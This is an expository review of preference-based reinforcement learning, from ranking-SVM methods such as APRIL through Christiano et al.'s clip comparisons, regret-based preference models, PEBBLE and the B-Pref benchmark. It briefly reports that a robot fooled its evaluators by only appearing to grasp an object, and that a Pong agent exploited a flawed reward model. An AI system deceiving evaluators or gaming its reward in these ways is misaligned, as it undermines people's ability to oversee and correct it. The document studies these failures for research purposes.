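$$\min_{w,\xi}\; F(w)=\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i \xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\,u_i^{+}-u_i^{-}\rangle\ge 1-\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i\ge 0,$$

where $u_i^{+}$ is the preferred run in comparison $i$ and $u_i^{-}$ is the other one. Each $\xi_i$ is the hinge loss for one comparison, and the first term penalises large weights. The constant $C$, which was 100 in the experiments, sets the balance between the two.

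Suppose the evaluator prefers a run with time shares $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ to the run above. The smallest weights that make its score 1 higher than the other run's are about $(-1.4, 2.1, -0.7)$. With these weights, time beside a wall raises a run's score, and time in open space or stuck in a corner lowers it.

### Expected utility of selection

These weights guide exploration poorly because a situation that no judged run has visited gets a weight of 0. The 2011 algorithm therefore added a bonus for behaviour unlike anything shown before. APRIL replaced the bonus with the expected utility of selection, a criterion that Viappiani and Boutilier had studied for recommendation systems.

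Many different weight vectors fit a handful of answers. Let $W$ be the set of all that do, $u^*$ the best run so far and $u$ a candidate. Whichever run wins the comparison becomes the new best, so its expected utility is

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u)=\mathbb{E}_{w\in W}\bigl[\max(\langle w,u\rangle,\langle w,u^*\rangle)\bigr]=\Pr(W^+)\,\mathbb{E}_{W^+}[\langle w,u\rangle]+\Pr(W^-)\,\mathbb{E}_{W^-}[\langle w,u^*\rangle].$$

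$W^+$ contains the weight vectors under which the candidate beats the best run so far, and $W^-$ contains the rest. Suppose two weight vectors are equally likely and the best run scores 5 under both. A safe candidate that scores 6 under both has an expected utility of selection of 6. A risky candidate that scores 9 under one and 1 under the other averages only 5, but the agent keeps the old run if the candidate scores lower. The risky candidate's expected utility of selection is therefore $(9+5)/2=7$, so the algorithm shows that one.

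Averaging over $W$ is too slow when $w$ has many entries, so APRIL makes two approximations. It replaces all of $W^+$ with a single vector $w^+$, which is the ranking SVM solution after adding the imagined answer that the candidate wins. It finds $w^-$ in the same way from the opposite answer. It then replaces the two probabilities with the inverse of the SVM objective $F$:

$$\mathrm{AEUS}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\langle w^+,u\rangle}{F(w^+)}+\frac{\langle w^-,u^*\rangle}{F(w^-)}\right].$$

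A large $F$ means that the imagined answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Suppose the candidate in the example is $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, which spends less time beside the wall and more time stuck than the best run. $F$ is 17.3 if the candidate wins and 9.3 if it loses, so the second term gets almost twice the weight of the first. The criterion also encourages exploration, because $w^+$ can give a positive weight to a situation that only the candidate has visited.

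In an artificial test with 1,000 candidates and 10 to 100 features, the approximation came close to an estimate based on 10,000 sampled weight vectors. Its advantage over random selection shrank as the number of features grew.

### The car and the cancer simulation

Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with two other methods. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, started with an expert's run. CMA-ES, a standard evolution strategy, learned no utility function. A program answered every query. All results are averages over 101 repetitions.

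In the cancer simulation, treatment now lasted twelve months and the dose could take any value between 0 and 1. The program preferred the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in its second iteration, and APRIL matched it after 15 iterations. CMA-ES remained far behind, particularly when the researchers added noise to the patient's response.

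In the valley task, the program preferred the car that reached the top sooner or, if neither reached it, the one that came closer. Inverse reinforcement learning needed seven iterations on average and APRIL again needed 15, while CMA-ES did not catch up. The paper's summary puts the number of rankings more cautiously at "a couple of dozen".

Fifteen yes-or-no answers carry at most 15 bits of information, which is very little for choosing 397 network weights. Most of the information came from simulation. In the 2011 maze experiment, the algorithm tried 70 policies before each new demonstration, so 39 demonstrations took about 2,700 runs of up to 2,000 steps. In the cancer task, APRIL averaged over 11 runs of each candidate, so if it tried 70 candidates per question, 15 questions would take 11,550 simulated courses of treatment.

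This is awkward for a method intended for robots without a good simulator. If each maze run took a real robot one minute, 2,700 runs would take 45 hours. The published experiments used a simulator, which avoided the problem.

### Allowing for the evaluator's mistakes

APRIL's selection criterion considers only utilities that fit every answer. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag) reports that trials with a robot showed this requirement to be unrealistic. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) uses a method that allows for mistaken answers.

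Let $z$ be the true difference in utility between two runs. If it is larger than a threshold $\delta$ in either direction, the evaluator always chooses correctly. Below the threshold, she prefers the first run with probability $\tfrac12+z/(2\delta)$. The algorithm doesn't know $\delta$ and treats every value between 0 and a maximum $M$ as equally likely. Averaging over these values gives, for $|z|<M$,

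$$\Pr(\text{first run preferred})=\frac12+\frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\ln\frac{M}{|z|}\right).$$

With $M=1$, the probability of a correct answer is 0.60 for a utility difference of 0.05, 0.80 for 0.25 and 0.92 for 0.5. Each answer has its own $\delta$, so one unusually large mistake does less damage than it would under a single fixed threshold. But the model assigns zero probability to mistakes when the difference exceeds $M$, so one such mistake would permanently eliminate the correct utility.

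The algorithm now keeps a probability distribution over utilities. To choose a query, it draws one utility and computes the best policy for it. It then averages all the utilities under which this policy beats the best run so far, computes the best policy for that average, and repeats these two steps until the expected utility of selection stops improving. This took fewer than 10 rounds, and Akrour and colleagues restarted it 10 times per query, so one query could require nearly 100 policy optimisations. On small problems, a complete experiment still took under a minute of computing, or ten minutes for the humanoid robot Nao.

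A simulated teacher gave the answers in three of the four tasks. The agent needed two answers on average to learn to keep a pole upright, 15 to ride a bicycle, and 30 to reach a goal in a 25-cell grid. In the fourth task, the Nao robot learned to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand, after 10 answers when the task had 13 states and after 24 when it had 20 states. The paper does not state who gave the answers in this task.

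Akrour and colleagues compare these figures favourably with the roughly 15 queries that Wilson and colleagues needed for the pole and the 20 for the bicycle. But Wilson's evaluator mostly saw clips of 10 steps, whereas a full run of the pole here had 3,000. At 0.1 seconds per step, as in the pole study described earlier, a full run would last five minutes. Watching two such runs would take a person longer than making 15 short comparisons at 19 seconds each.

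The grid experiment also showed that the number of mistakes depends on the algorithm as well as on the teacher. The same simulated teacher made more mistakes when the algorithm assumed that she was unreliable, because it learned more slowly and kept showing her poor runs that were hard to tell apart. Mistakes were most common at the start, when all the behaviour was bad.

### A real robot and human evaluators

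In *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had already tested the mistake model on a real robot, acting as the evaluators themselves. A small wheeled robot had to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. After each run of 80 time steps, the evaluator touched the front sensors if the run was better than the best so far or the back sensors if it was worse, then returned the robot to its starting position. In all five repetitions, the robot had learned to reach the goal after five answers.

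One evaluator mistakenly preferred a run that spent much less time at the goal. The weight for "nothing in sight" then rose above all the others and misdirected the next policy, but the algorithm recovered after one more answer. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* describes a third possible answer, "comparable", which the evaluator gave by touching the side sensors. It was useful when both runs were equally bad.

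Five answers were enough partly because the researchers had already reduced the camera image to 16 states, defined five movements and supplied a table of how each movement changes the state.

### Learning from runs that nobody judged

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did not need such a table or transitions collected in advance. They learned a reward-based utility, which in their case scores single states. In each iteration, the current policy produces ten runs. The algorithm selects the run with the highest estimated utility, and the evaluator compares it with the best run so far.

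She never sees the other nine runs, but the algorithm still learns from them, because a record that action $a$ led from state $s$ to state $s'$ remains valid whatever she prefers. After each answer, the algorithm recalculates the utility of every stored transition and uses all of them to estimate the long-term value of each action. It then shifts the policy towards the better actions, but limits how far the policy can change in one update. This limit keeps behaviour varied, so the agent can explore without a special criterion like APRIL's.

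Wirth and colleagues tried two ways of fitting the utility function. One drew samples from a probability distribution over the weights, which took 80 to 150 seconds per update. The other was a linear program, an optimisation problem with a fast standard solution:

$$\max_w \sum_k c(d_k)\quad\text{subject to } |w_j|\le 1,\qquad c(d)=\begin{cases}d & \text{if } d>0\\ 2d & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

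where $d_k$ is the lead of the preferred run in comparison $k$. A disagreement with the evaluator counts twice as much as an agreement of the same size. Solving this took less than 0.1 seconds, although fitting the policy took longer than either method.

The linear program did well in all the tests. On the grid, it learned faster than the sampling methods and Programming by Feedback. On the bicycle, it did about as well as the better sampling method. On the pendulum swing-up task, it improved fastest at first, but one sampling method later overtook it. On a two-part pendulum, after 15 iterations, its median policy needed 211 steps to reach the goal, compared with 385 for the earlier EPMC algorithm.

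The sampling therefore gained little for the computation it required, but the simulated teacher made no mistakes. Sampling might help more with a fallible person, which the researchers left for later work. They also tuned three settings by hand on the test tasks, which would again have required extra answers from a human evaluator.

### What replaced the questions

The table sets the answers used in several of these experiments beside the experience that the algorithms required.

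| Task and year | Answers | Experience | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 2011 | 39 rankings | About 2,700 runs of up to 2,000 steps | Program |
| Wheeled robot, 2013 | 5 | Transition table supplied in advance | The researchers |
| Grid, 2014 | 30 | 1,000 recorded transitions | Program |
| Pole, 2014 | 2 | 33,000 recorded transitions | Program |
| Bicycle, 2016 | 26 | 12,500 steps | Program |
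| Pendulum swing-up, 2016 | 41 | 24,000 steps | Program |
| Two-part pendulum, 2016 | 16 | 75,000 steps | Program |

The tasks and standards of success differ too much for the table to rank the methods, but it does show that the savings came from data collected in advance. The pole's 33,000 transitions, at 0.1 seconds each, amount to 55 minutes of random movement. Such movement covers most of what can happen to a pole, but in harder tasks it may never reach the states that matter. Wirth and colleagues' 2017 survey calls it unrealistic in many settings to collect enough data in advance. Their own method has a similar weakness. On the two-part pendulum, random policies seldom reached the goal within 500 steps, which left the teacher with nothing to compare. The researchers therefore made sure every repetition produced a preference within the first three iterations.

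Good features also reduced the number of answers needed. The pole task took only two, partly because nine features, each measuring closeness to a particular angle and speed, already described the pole's motion well. The grid task took 30, which Akrour and colleagues attribute to the algorithm treating every cell as unrelated to its neighbours. The 2016 method placed its features automatically around observed states, but still assumed that utility was a weighted sum of them.

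## Short video clips and a neural reward model

The utility functions in APRIL and its successors were weighted sums of features, and a few dozen answers were enough to set the weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used deep neural networks for both the policy and the utility function. Its agents learned to move simulated robots and to play Atari video games from screen images, without hand-designed features. Learning each task took hundreds or thousands of answers, so the researchers made each question very short.

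Wirth and colleagues classify the method as using a reward-based utility, undirected exploration and interleaved queries. It is one of only two algorithms in their overview that they list without a special requirement, such as a known transition model or a small set of states. They note, however, that it needs many preferences.

### Three processes at once

The method keeps a policy and a reward model, a network that scores each observation and action. Three processes update them:

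1. The agent acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. A program cuts clips of 1 to 2 seconds from the agent's trajectories and shows them to the evaluator in pairs.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps training while the evaluator thinks or takes a break. Because the reward model changes during training, the researchers chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and tend to still work when the reward changes.

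The evaluator can choose either clip, call them a tie, or answer "can't tell". The program counts a tie as half a preference for each clip and discards pairs she can't judge. The interface therefore separates indifference from incomparability.

Christiano and colleagues also had to remove hints about the goal from the environments. Ending a simulation when the robot falls over reveals that falling matters, so they let every episode continue and replaced the early ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black bar.

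### Three networks and their disagreements

The reward model predicts answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the sum of the scores in each clip. Christiano and colleagues added the assumption that the evaluator answers at random 10% of the time. If $d$ is the difference between the two sums, the predicted probability that she prefers the first clip becomes

$$0.9\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}+0.05.$$

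This limits the damage from careless answers. Suppose she presses the wrong button for an obvious pair, with $d=-10$. The ordinary log loss would be 10, but assuming that some answers are random reduces it to just under 3, and it stays below 3 however obvious the pair is.

The reward model is an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each trains on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so the networks differ most where data are scarce. The agent receives the average of their rescaled scores.

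The ensemble also selects the queries. The program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, has each network predict the answer, and keeps the pairs whose predictions vary most. If the three networks give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, the pair is a good candidate. If all three give it 50%, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as APRIL's selection criterion is meant to do.

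In the robot tasks, about a quarter of the questions were asked at the start, about clips from an untrained policy. The rate of questions then fell gradually and had halved after two million time steps. For the Atari games, the program trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones had enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 answers, it had stopped using 2,500 of them.

### Human and synthetic answers

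Contractors judged most of the standard tasks, and the researchers answered the questions about new behaviours. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. The table gives the number of answers per task. The times in its first and last rows are calculated from that range.

| Task | Answers | Evaluator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Each of eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | 35 to 58 minutes |
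| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 | Up to about 5 hours |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Under an hour |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Under an hour |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | 1,300 | 65 to 108 minutes |

The researchers report five hours for an Atari game, which implies about 3.3 seconds for each of the 5,500 answers. At 5 seconds each, the answers would take more than seven and a half hours.

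For comparison, a simulated teacher answered the same kinds of questions by always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 of these answers nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 answers, they did slightly better than agents trained with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the reward model also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to high reward, which guided the agent earlier.

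On most robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient as synthetic answers and equally efficient. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human answers worked significantly better. Contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The gain therefore came from a better description of the goal, not from more accurate answers.

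On most Atari games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 5,500 synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic answers. The contractors who gave the human answers made mistakes and disagreed with one another. They also worked at uneven times, so many of their answers concerned the same stage of training.

In Enduro, a racing game, human answers trained a better agent than synthetic answers did. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed A3C, the standard algorithm trained on the real score. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, while the one trained on synthetic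 answers eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch, which would explain why human answers worked less well than synthetic ones.

These comparisons are less certain than they look, because each human result comes from a single training run, whereas the synthetic results are averages of three or five runs. An author also judged the clips for two of the eight robot tasks because time was short.

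### A backflip and a trick

The new behaviours had no reward function to compare with, so the researchers judged the results by eye. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience learning a backflip, while the evaluator worked for less than an hour. OpenAI researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip. It worked, but they considered the resulting backflip much less elegant.

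Evaluators can also reward the wrong thing without noticing. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. More questions of the same kind would not have helped, because the evaluators could not see the mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

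### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing or replacing them one by one, with synthetic answers throughout.

The most serious failure came from asking people all the questions at the start of training, so that the reward model was trained only on a beginner's behaviour. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains how this happens. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no one has judged, and the reward model has to estimate their value. If the estimate is too high, the agent has an incentive to seek out those situations, and the error remains unless people give new answers.

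Someone therefore has to be available throughout training, which took about a day for an Atari game. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and sometimes had to wait because the server ran out of clips. When one contractor departed from the usual schedule, the robot's progress became irregular. The five hours of answering do not include this waiting or reflect the inconvenience of working at set times.

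Choosing queries at random worked better on some tasks than choosing them by the ensemble's disagreement, so the extra computation for selecting queries did not reliably save human effort. Another version replaced the ensemble with a single network and also had to choose its queries at random, because measuring disagreement requires more than one network. Christiano and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about the ensemble.

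The researchers also tested scores in place of comparisons. The simulated teacher gave the true total reward of each clip, and the network learned to predict it. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied too much in size to predict easily. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The simulated teacher's scores were perfectly consistent, but the researchers found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, so the experiment probably understates the advantage of comparisons for human evaluators.

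### How long a clip should be

Single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks, and matching the clips' results would have required many more comparisons. Longer clips generally gave more information per comparison but less per frame.

The best clip length also depends on how long people take to answer. Evaluators needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips their time grew roughly in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest clips for which this relationship held.

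Suppose every comparison takes at least 3 seconds, and clips longer than one second take 3 seconds per second of video. In half an hour, an evaluator can compare 600 pairs of half-second clips, 600 pairs of one-second clips or 150 pairs of four-second clips. The one-second clips are better than the half-second ones because they contain more information and take no longer to judge. The four-second clips add up to the same amount of video as the one-second clips, but they give less information in total because longer clips give less information per frame.

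### What the answers cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for an Atari game cost about \$25, which paid for one day on a rented machine with a single graphics processor. Collecting 5,000 human answers took roughly five hours, which cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. Halving it would have saved \$18 of the \$61 total.

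This depends on the evaluator's wage. If the task needed a specialist at \$100 an hour, five hours would cost \$500, twenty times as much as the computing. The estimate also covers only one training run. Leike and colleagues, who also co-wrote the paper, were less satisfied with the number of answers and wrote that it would have to fall for real-world use.

The evaluators saw only about 0.6% of what an Atari agent did in training. The agent trained for 50 million time steps, which would take more than 900 hours to watch at normal speed, and the 5,500 pairs of clips contained about five hours of video.

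Christiano and colleagues also compare their method with APRIL and Programming by Feedback, in which evaluators judge whole trajectories. They say they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons but needed less than ten times as much human time. For both figures to hold, comparing whole trajectories must take more than ten times as long as comparing clips, or more than 30 to 50 seconds per comparison. That is plausible for long runs, such as the five-minute ones in the pole task. But programs gave most of the answers in the earlier experiments, so the human time for those experiments is largely hypothetical.

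### Clips that start in different situations

Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle trajectories with different starting states, where a person may prefer one trajectory only because it began in a more favourable state. Yet their survey covers Christiano and colleagues' method, which compares clips that generally start in different states.

The method avoids part of the problem because it scores states and actions rather than policies. If a robot is upright in one clip only because it started that way, the reward model can still correctly learn that being upright is good. This works as long as the evaluator judges only what happens in the clip. Contractors were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen", to consider only events they had seen, and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. For the Atari games, they first had to play for five minutes.

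These instructions are needed because the reward model treats each answer as a comparison of the summed rewards in two clips. An evaluator who makes allowances for a difficult start, or considers what will happen after the clip ends, is not making that comparison.

### Summed reward or good decisions

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the 2022 paper by Bradley Knox and colleagues, argues that people do answer a different question and prefer the clip with less regret. This is the regret of a single clip, not of a whole learning process. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_L$ is

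$$V^*(s_0)-\Bigl(\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t+V^*(s_L)\Bigr),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward that the agent could still earn from state $s$. The formula compares what was possible at the start with what the agent collected plus what is still possible at the end. A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of 0.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal 5 steps away. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that the evaluator is equally likely to prefer either clip. But clip A ends 3 steps from the goal and has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$, while clip B ends 7 steps away and has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$. With the usual sigmoid, the regret model predicts that the evaluator prefers clip A with a probability of 0.98.

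The models also differ when luck is involved. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets a high reward from a poor decision. The summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the winner to someone who didn't buy a ticket, and the regret model predicts the opposite.

To test the two models, the researchers taught people recruited online to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost a little. The participants learned these amounts, so the researchers knew the reward their choices were based on. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

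Regret predicted the participants' answers better than summed reward did, with an average log loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer a participant actually gave, so regret still left much of what people chose unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started.

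The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With 181 or more answers, both models always led to nearly optimal driving, but with sets of 18 to 91, the regret model did so more often. This was even though the researchers had collected some of the answers specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse without them than driving at random.

### Why the summed-reward model can fail

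This is partly because comparing equal-length clips can't show whether every step should earn a little more or less. If each step in the robot example earned +1 instead of −1, every two-step clip would gain 4 points. The differences between clips would stay the same, so the summed-reward model would predict the same answers, but the best policy would now be to avoid the goal and keep collecting points. The regret model's predictions can differ between the two rewards because they make different decisions optimal.

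Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every episode the same length, though their stated reason was to remove hints about the goal. When lengths are equal, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes every episode's total by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues suggest that the weakness of the summed-reward model may partly explain why fixed-length episodes became common.

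The regret model demands more of evaluators, who have to recognise good decisions, and this is harder in an unfamiliar task. It also takes more computation because it requires $V^*$, which depends on the best policy for the reward still being learned. In principle, the task would have to be solved again after each change to the reward. Knox and colleagues used an approximation based on a set of policies prepared in advance and a reward that was a weighted sum of features. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method by Joey Hejna and colleagues that avoids this calculation by learning a policy directly from regret-based preferences.

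*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm fits summed reward. The two formulas have the same form, so the network learns a score that is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for the others. In the robot example, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2. An agent could act well by choosing the highest-scoring action in each state, without planning ahead. This may partly explain why human answers worked so well in Enduro, where contractors rewarded progress before the agent had passed any cars.

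### Changing the evaluator or changing the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways to make people's answers fit the algorithm's assumptions. In one delivery-task experiment, the screen showed either the summed reward or the regret of each path, and people's answers shifted towards the choices implied by whichever number they saw. In practice the reward is unknown, so the study also tested training people and changing the question.

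Training people in either model moved their answers towards that model when they judged the task they had trained on. Only training in summed reward carried over to a new task. Answers from people trained in summed reward still fitted that model less well than untrained people's answers fitted the regret model.

The wording of the question had a smaller effect. Each group of nine people answered one of three questions, "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge paths by the quality of the decisions. The question about outcomes resembles Christiano and colleagues' instructions, so their contractors may have judged more by summed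 reward than people would without guidance.

In the original delivery task, training people to judge by summed reward brought their answers closer to the summed-reward model's predictions, but the agent drove worse with rewards learned from those answers than with rewards learned from untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to the model's difficulty in identifying the right reward.

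*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) returns to comparing whole trajectories. If two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, comparing them by regret gives the same result as comparing them by summed reward. A simulated teacher can then answer by summed reward without contradicting the evidence about how people judge. However, whole trajectories make credit assignment harder than short clips do.

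*SP3O* (2026) keeps short clips but questions whether evaluators know the best policy well enough to judge regret. It assumes instead that evaluators add the reward in the clip to a rough estimate of how well the policy they are watching would do afterwards. Suppose a robot walks up to a ladder that it always falls off. An evaluator who judges by regret gives it credit for reaching the ladder, since a perfect climber could go on from there. An evaluator in the SP3O model expects the fall and rates the clip lower.

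The models also give different results for clips that start in different places. The table adds two clips to the earlier example, on the assumption that the robot will head straight for the goal after each clip ends.

| Clip | Steps from goal, start to end | Summed reward | Regret | Reward plus expected future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to 3 | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| B | 5 to 7 | −2 | 4 | −9 |
| C | 3 to 5 | −2 | 4 | −7 |
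| D | 10 to 8 | −2 | 0 | −10 |

Regret and expected future both favour clip A over clip B. Between C and D, the regret model favours D, because the robot in D moved in the right direction. The SP3O model favours C, because the robot in C is still closer to the goal despite two wrong steps. The summed-reward model scores C and D equally.

The SP3O algorithm learns a policy without a reward model, which saves memory and computation, but it requires an estimate of how strong each preference is. It therefore collects several answers about the same pair and converts the share of votes into a difference in value. If three out of four evaluators prefer one clip, the estimated difference is $\ln 3\approx1.1$. With four answers per pair, 700 pairs would take 2,800 answers, or about three hours of human time at 4 seconds each.

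## PEBBLE and the reuse of experience to save comparisons

In Christiano and colleagues' method, someone has to answer questions throughout training. Training is slow partly because the policy gradient algorithms are on-policy, meaning that each update uses fresh runs of the current policy and then discards them. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) instead stored everything the agent did and reused it. They also let the agent explore alone before anyone answered a question. They argue that slow learning wastes answers as well as simulation, because more answers go to comparing the agent's failures before it behaves reasonably well.

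### Exploring before the first question

Comparing early clips reveals little, because a policy with random weights makes a simulated robot twitch and fall over. PEBBLE therefore begins with 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states visited so far. The reward is about −0.7 when that state is 0.5 away and −3.0 when it is 0.05 away, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere new. This phase needs no human answers and very little simulation.

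Questions then come in sessions. For Walker, a two-legged robot, a budget of 1,400 answers meant a session of 140 questions every 20,000 steps, each about a pair of 50-step clips. At 4 seconds per answer, the middle of the range for Christiano and colleagues' contractors, a session would take a person about nine minutes.

PEBBLE usually selects the pairs for which the reward model's predicted probability is closest to 50%. Christiano and colleagues' criterion would skip such a pair if all their networks predicted 50%.

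### Scoring old experience again

To reuse stored experience, PEBBLE needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from the runs of earlier policies. It uses a standard one called soft actor-critic, which estimates the long-term value $Q$ of each action by fitting it to a target:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\approx \hat r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

$V$ is the estimated value of the next state and $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for the step. This score goes out of date as the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gives 0.6 to a step in which the robot slides along on its knees, because everything else the robot has tried is worse. After another session, the model gives the same step −0.4. If the stored score stays at 0.6, the agent keeps learning that sliding is good.

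PEBBLE therefore recalculates the score of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. This takes one pass of a small network over the data and no new simulation. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann did the same with a linear utility function in 2016, and PEBBLE extends the method to neural networks.

Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, with 1,400 answers. Rescoring alone improved the result considerably, and exploring first improved it further. Exploring first also helped a version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two of three robots, so the saving from exploring first doesn't depend on reusing experience.

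### Results with a perfect teacher and with the researchers

In the main experiments, a simulated teacher that made no mistakes answered the questions. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. The comparison method, Preference PPO, combines Christiano and colleagues' reward learning with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. With 1,400 or 2,100 answers, it fell short of PPO trained on the true reward.

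PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot arm tasks such as opening a door. These tasks took far more answers, with the largest budgets ranging up to 10,000 for four of them and 50,000 for the other two. At 4 seconds each, 50,000 answers would take a person more than 55 hours, so PEBBLE may be impractical for some tasks even though it was more efficient than its competitor.

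In separate experiments, the researchers answered the questions themselves. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 answers, a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50, and Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. The standard reward for Walker mistakenly gave the highest scores to an agent that walked on one leg, so they used 200 answers to teach the robot to walk on both.

Christiano and colleagues used 900 answers for a backflip. The drop to 50 is impressive, but the researchers judged both results by eye, and nobody ran the older method with the same people. Lee and colleagues report that each experiment took at most an hour of human time. Two hundred answers in an hour would be 18 seconds each, so either the work took much less than an hour or people spent much of the time waiting.

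### Teachers that make mistakes

Researchers have an obvious reason to use simulated teachers. Averaging over ten runs with 1,400 answers each would take a person almost 16 hours, for one version of one algorithm on one task. But a perfect teacher is unrealistic, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with imperfect ones. The probability that a teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 2 follows the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings:

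$$\Pr(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1}+e^{\beta G_2}},\qquad G_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t^i,a_t^i),$$

where $H$ is the clip length, $\beta$ sets how consistent the teacher is and $\gamma$ how much weight it gives to the beginning of the clip. The perfect teacher has $\gamma=1$ and an infinitely large $\beta$. Each of the others changes one thing:

- The *noisy* teacher has $\beta=1$. If two clips earn 25 and 24, it picks the better one 73% of the time. If they earn 25 and 20, it almost never errs.
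- The *mistaken* teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the pair.
- The *short-sighted* teacher has $\gamma=0.9$, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight.
- The *skipping* teacher declines to answer if neither clip earns more than a threshold.
- The *tying* teacher calls a tie if the difference between the clips is below a threshold.

The thresholds rise as the agent improves. If it earns 500 points in a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step clip earns 25, and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 2.5.

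Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO on Walker, Quadruped and two robot arm tasks, and PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers, which sometimes give wrong answers. Lee and colleagues do not discuss the results for the short-sighted teacher separately.

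On Quadruped, the skipping and tying teachers produced better agents than the perfect one. This may be because the perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips differ by only a hundredth of a point, and the reward model then treats a trivial difference as a real preference. If so, "tie" and "can't tell" buttons help training as well as being convenient for the evaluator.

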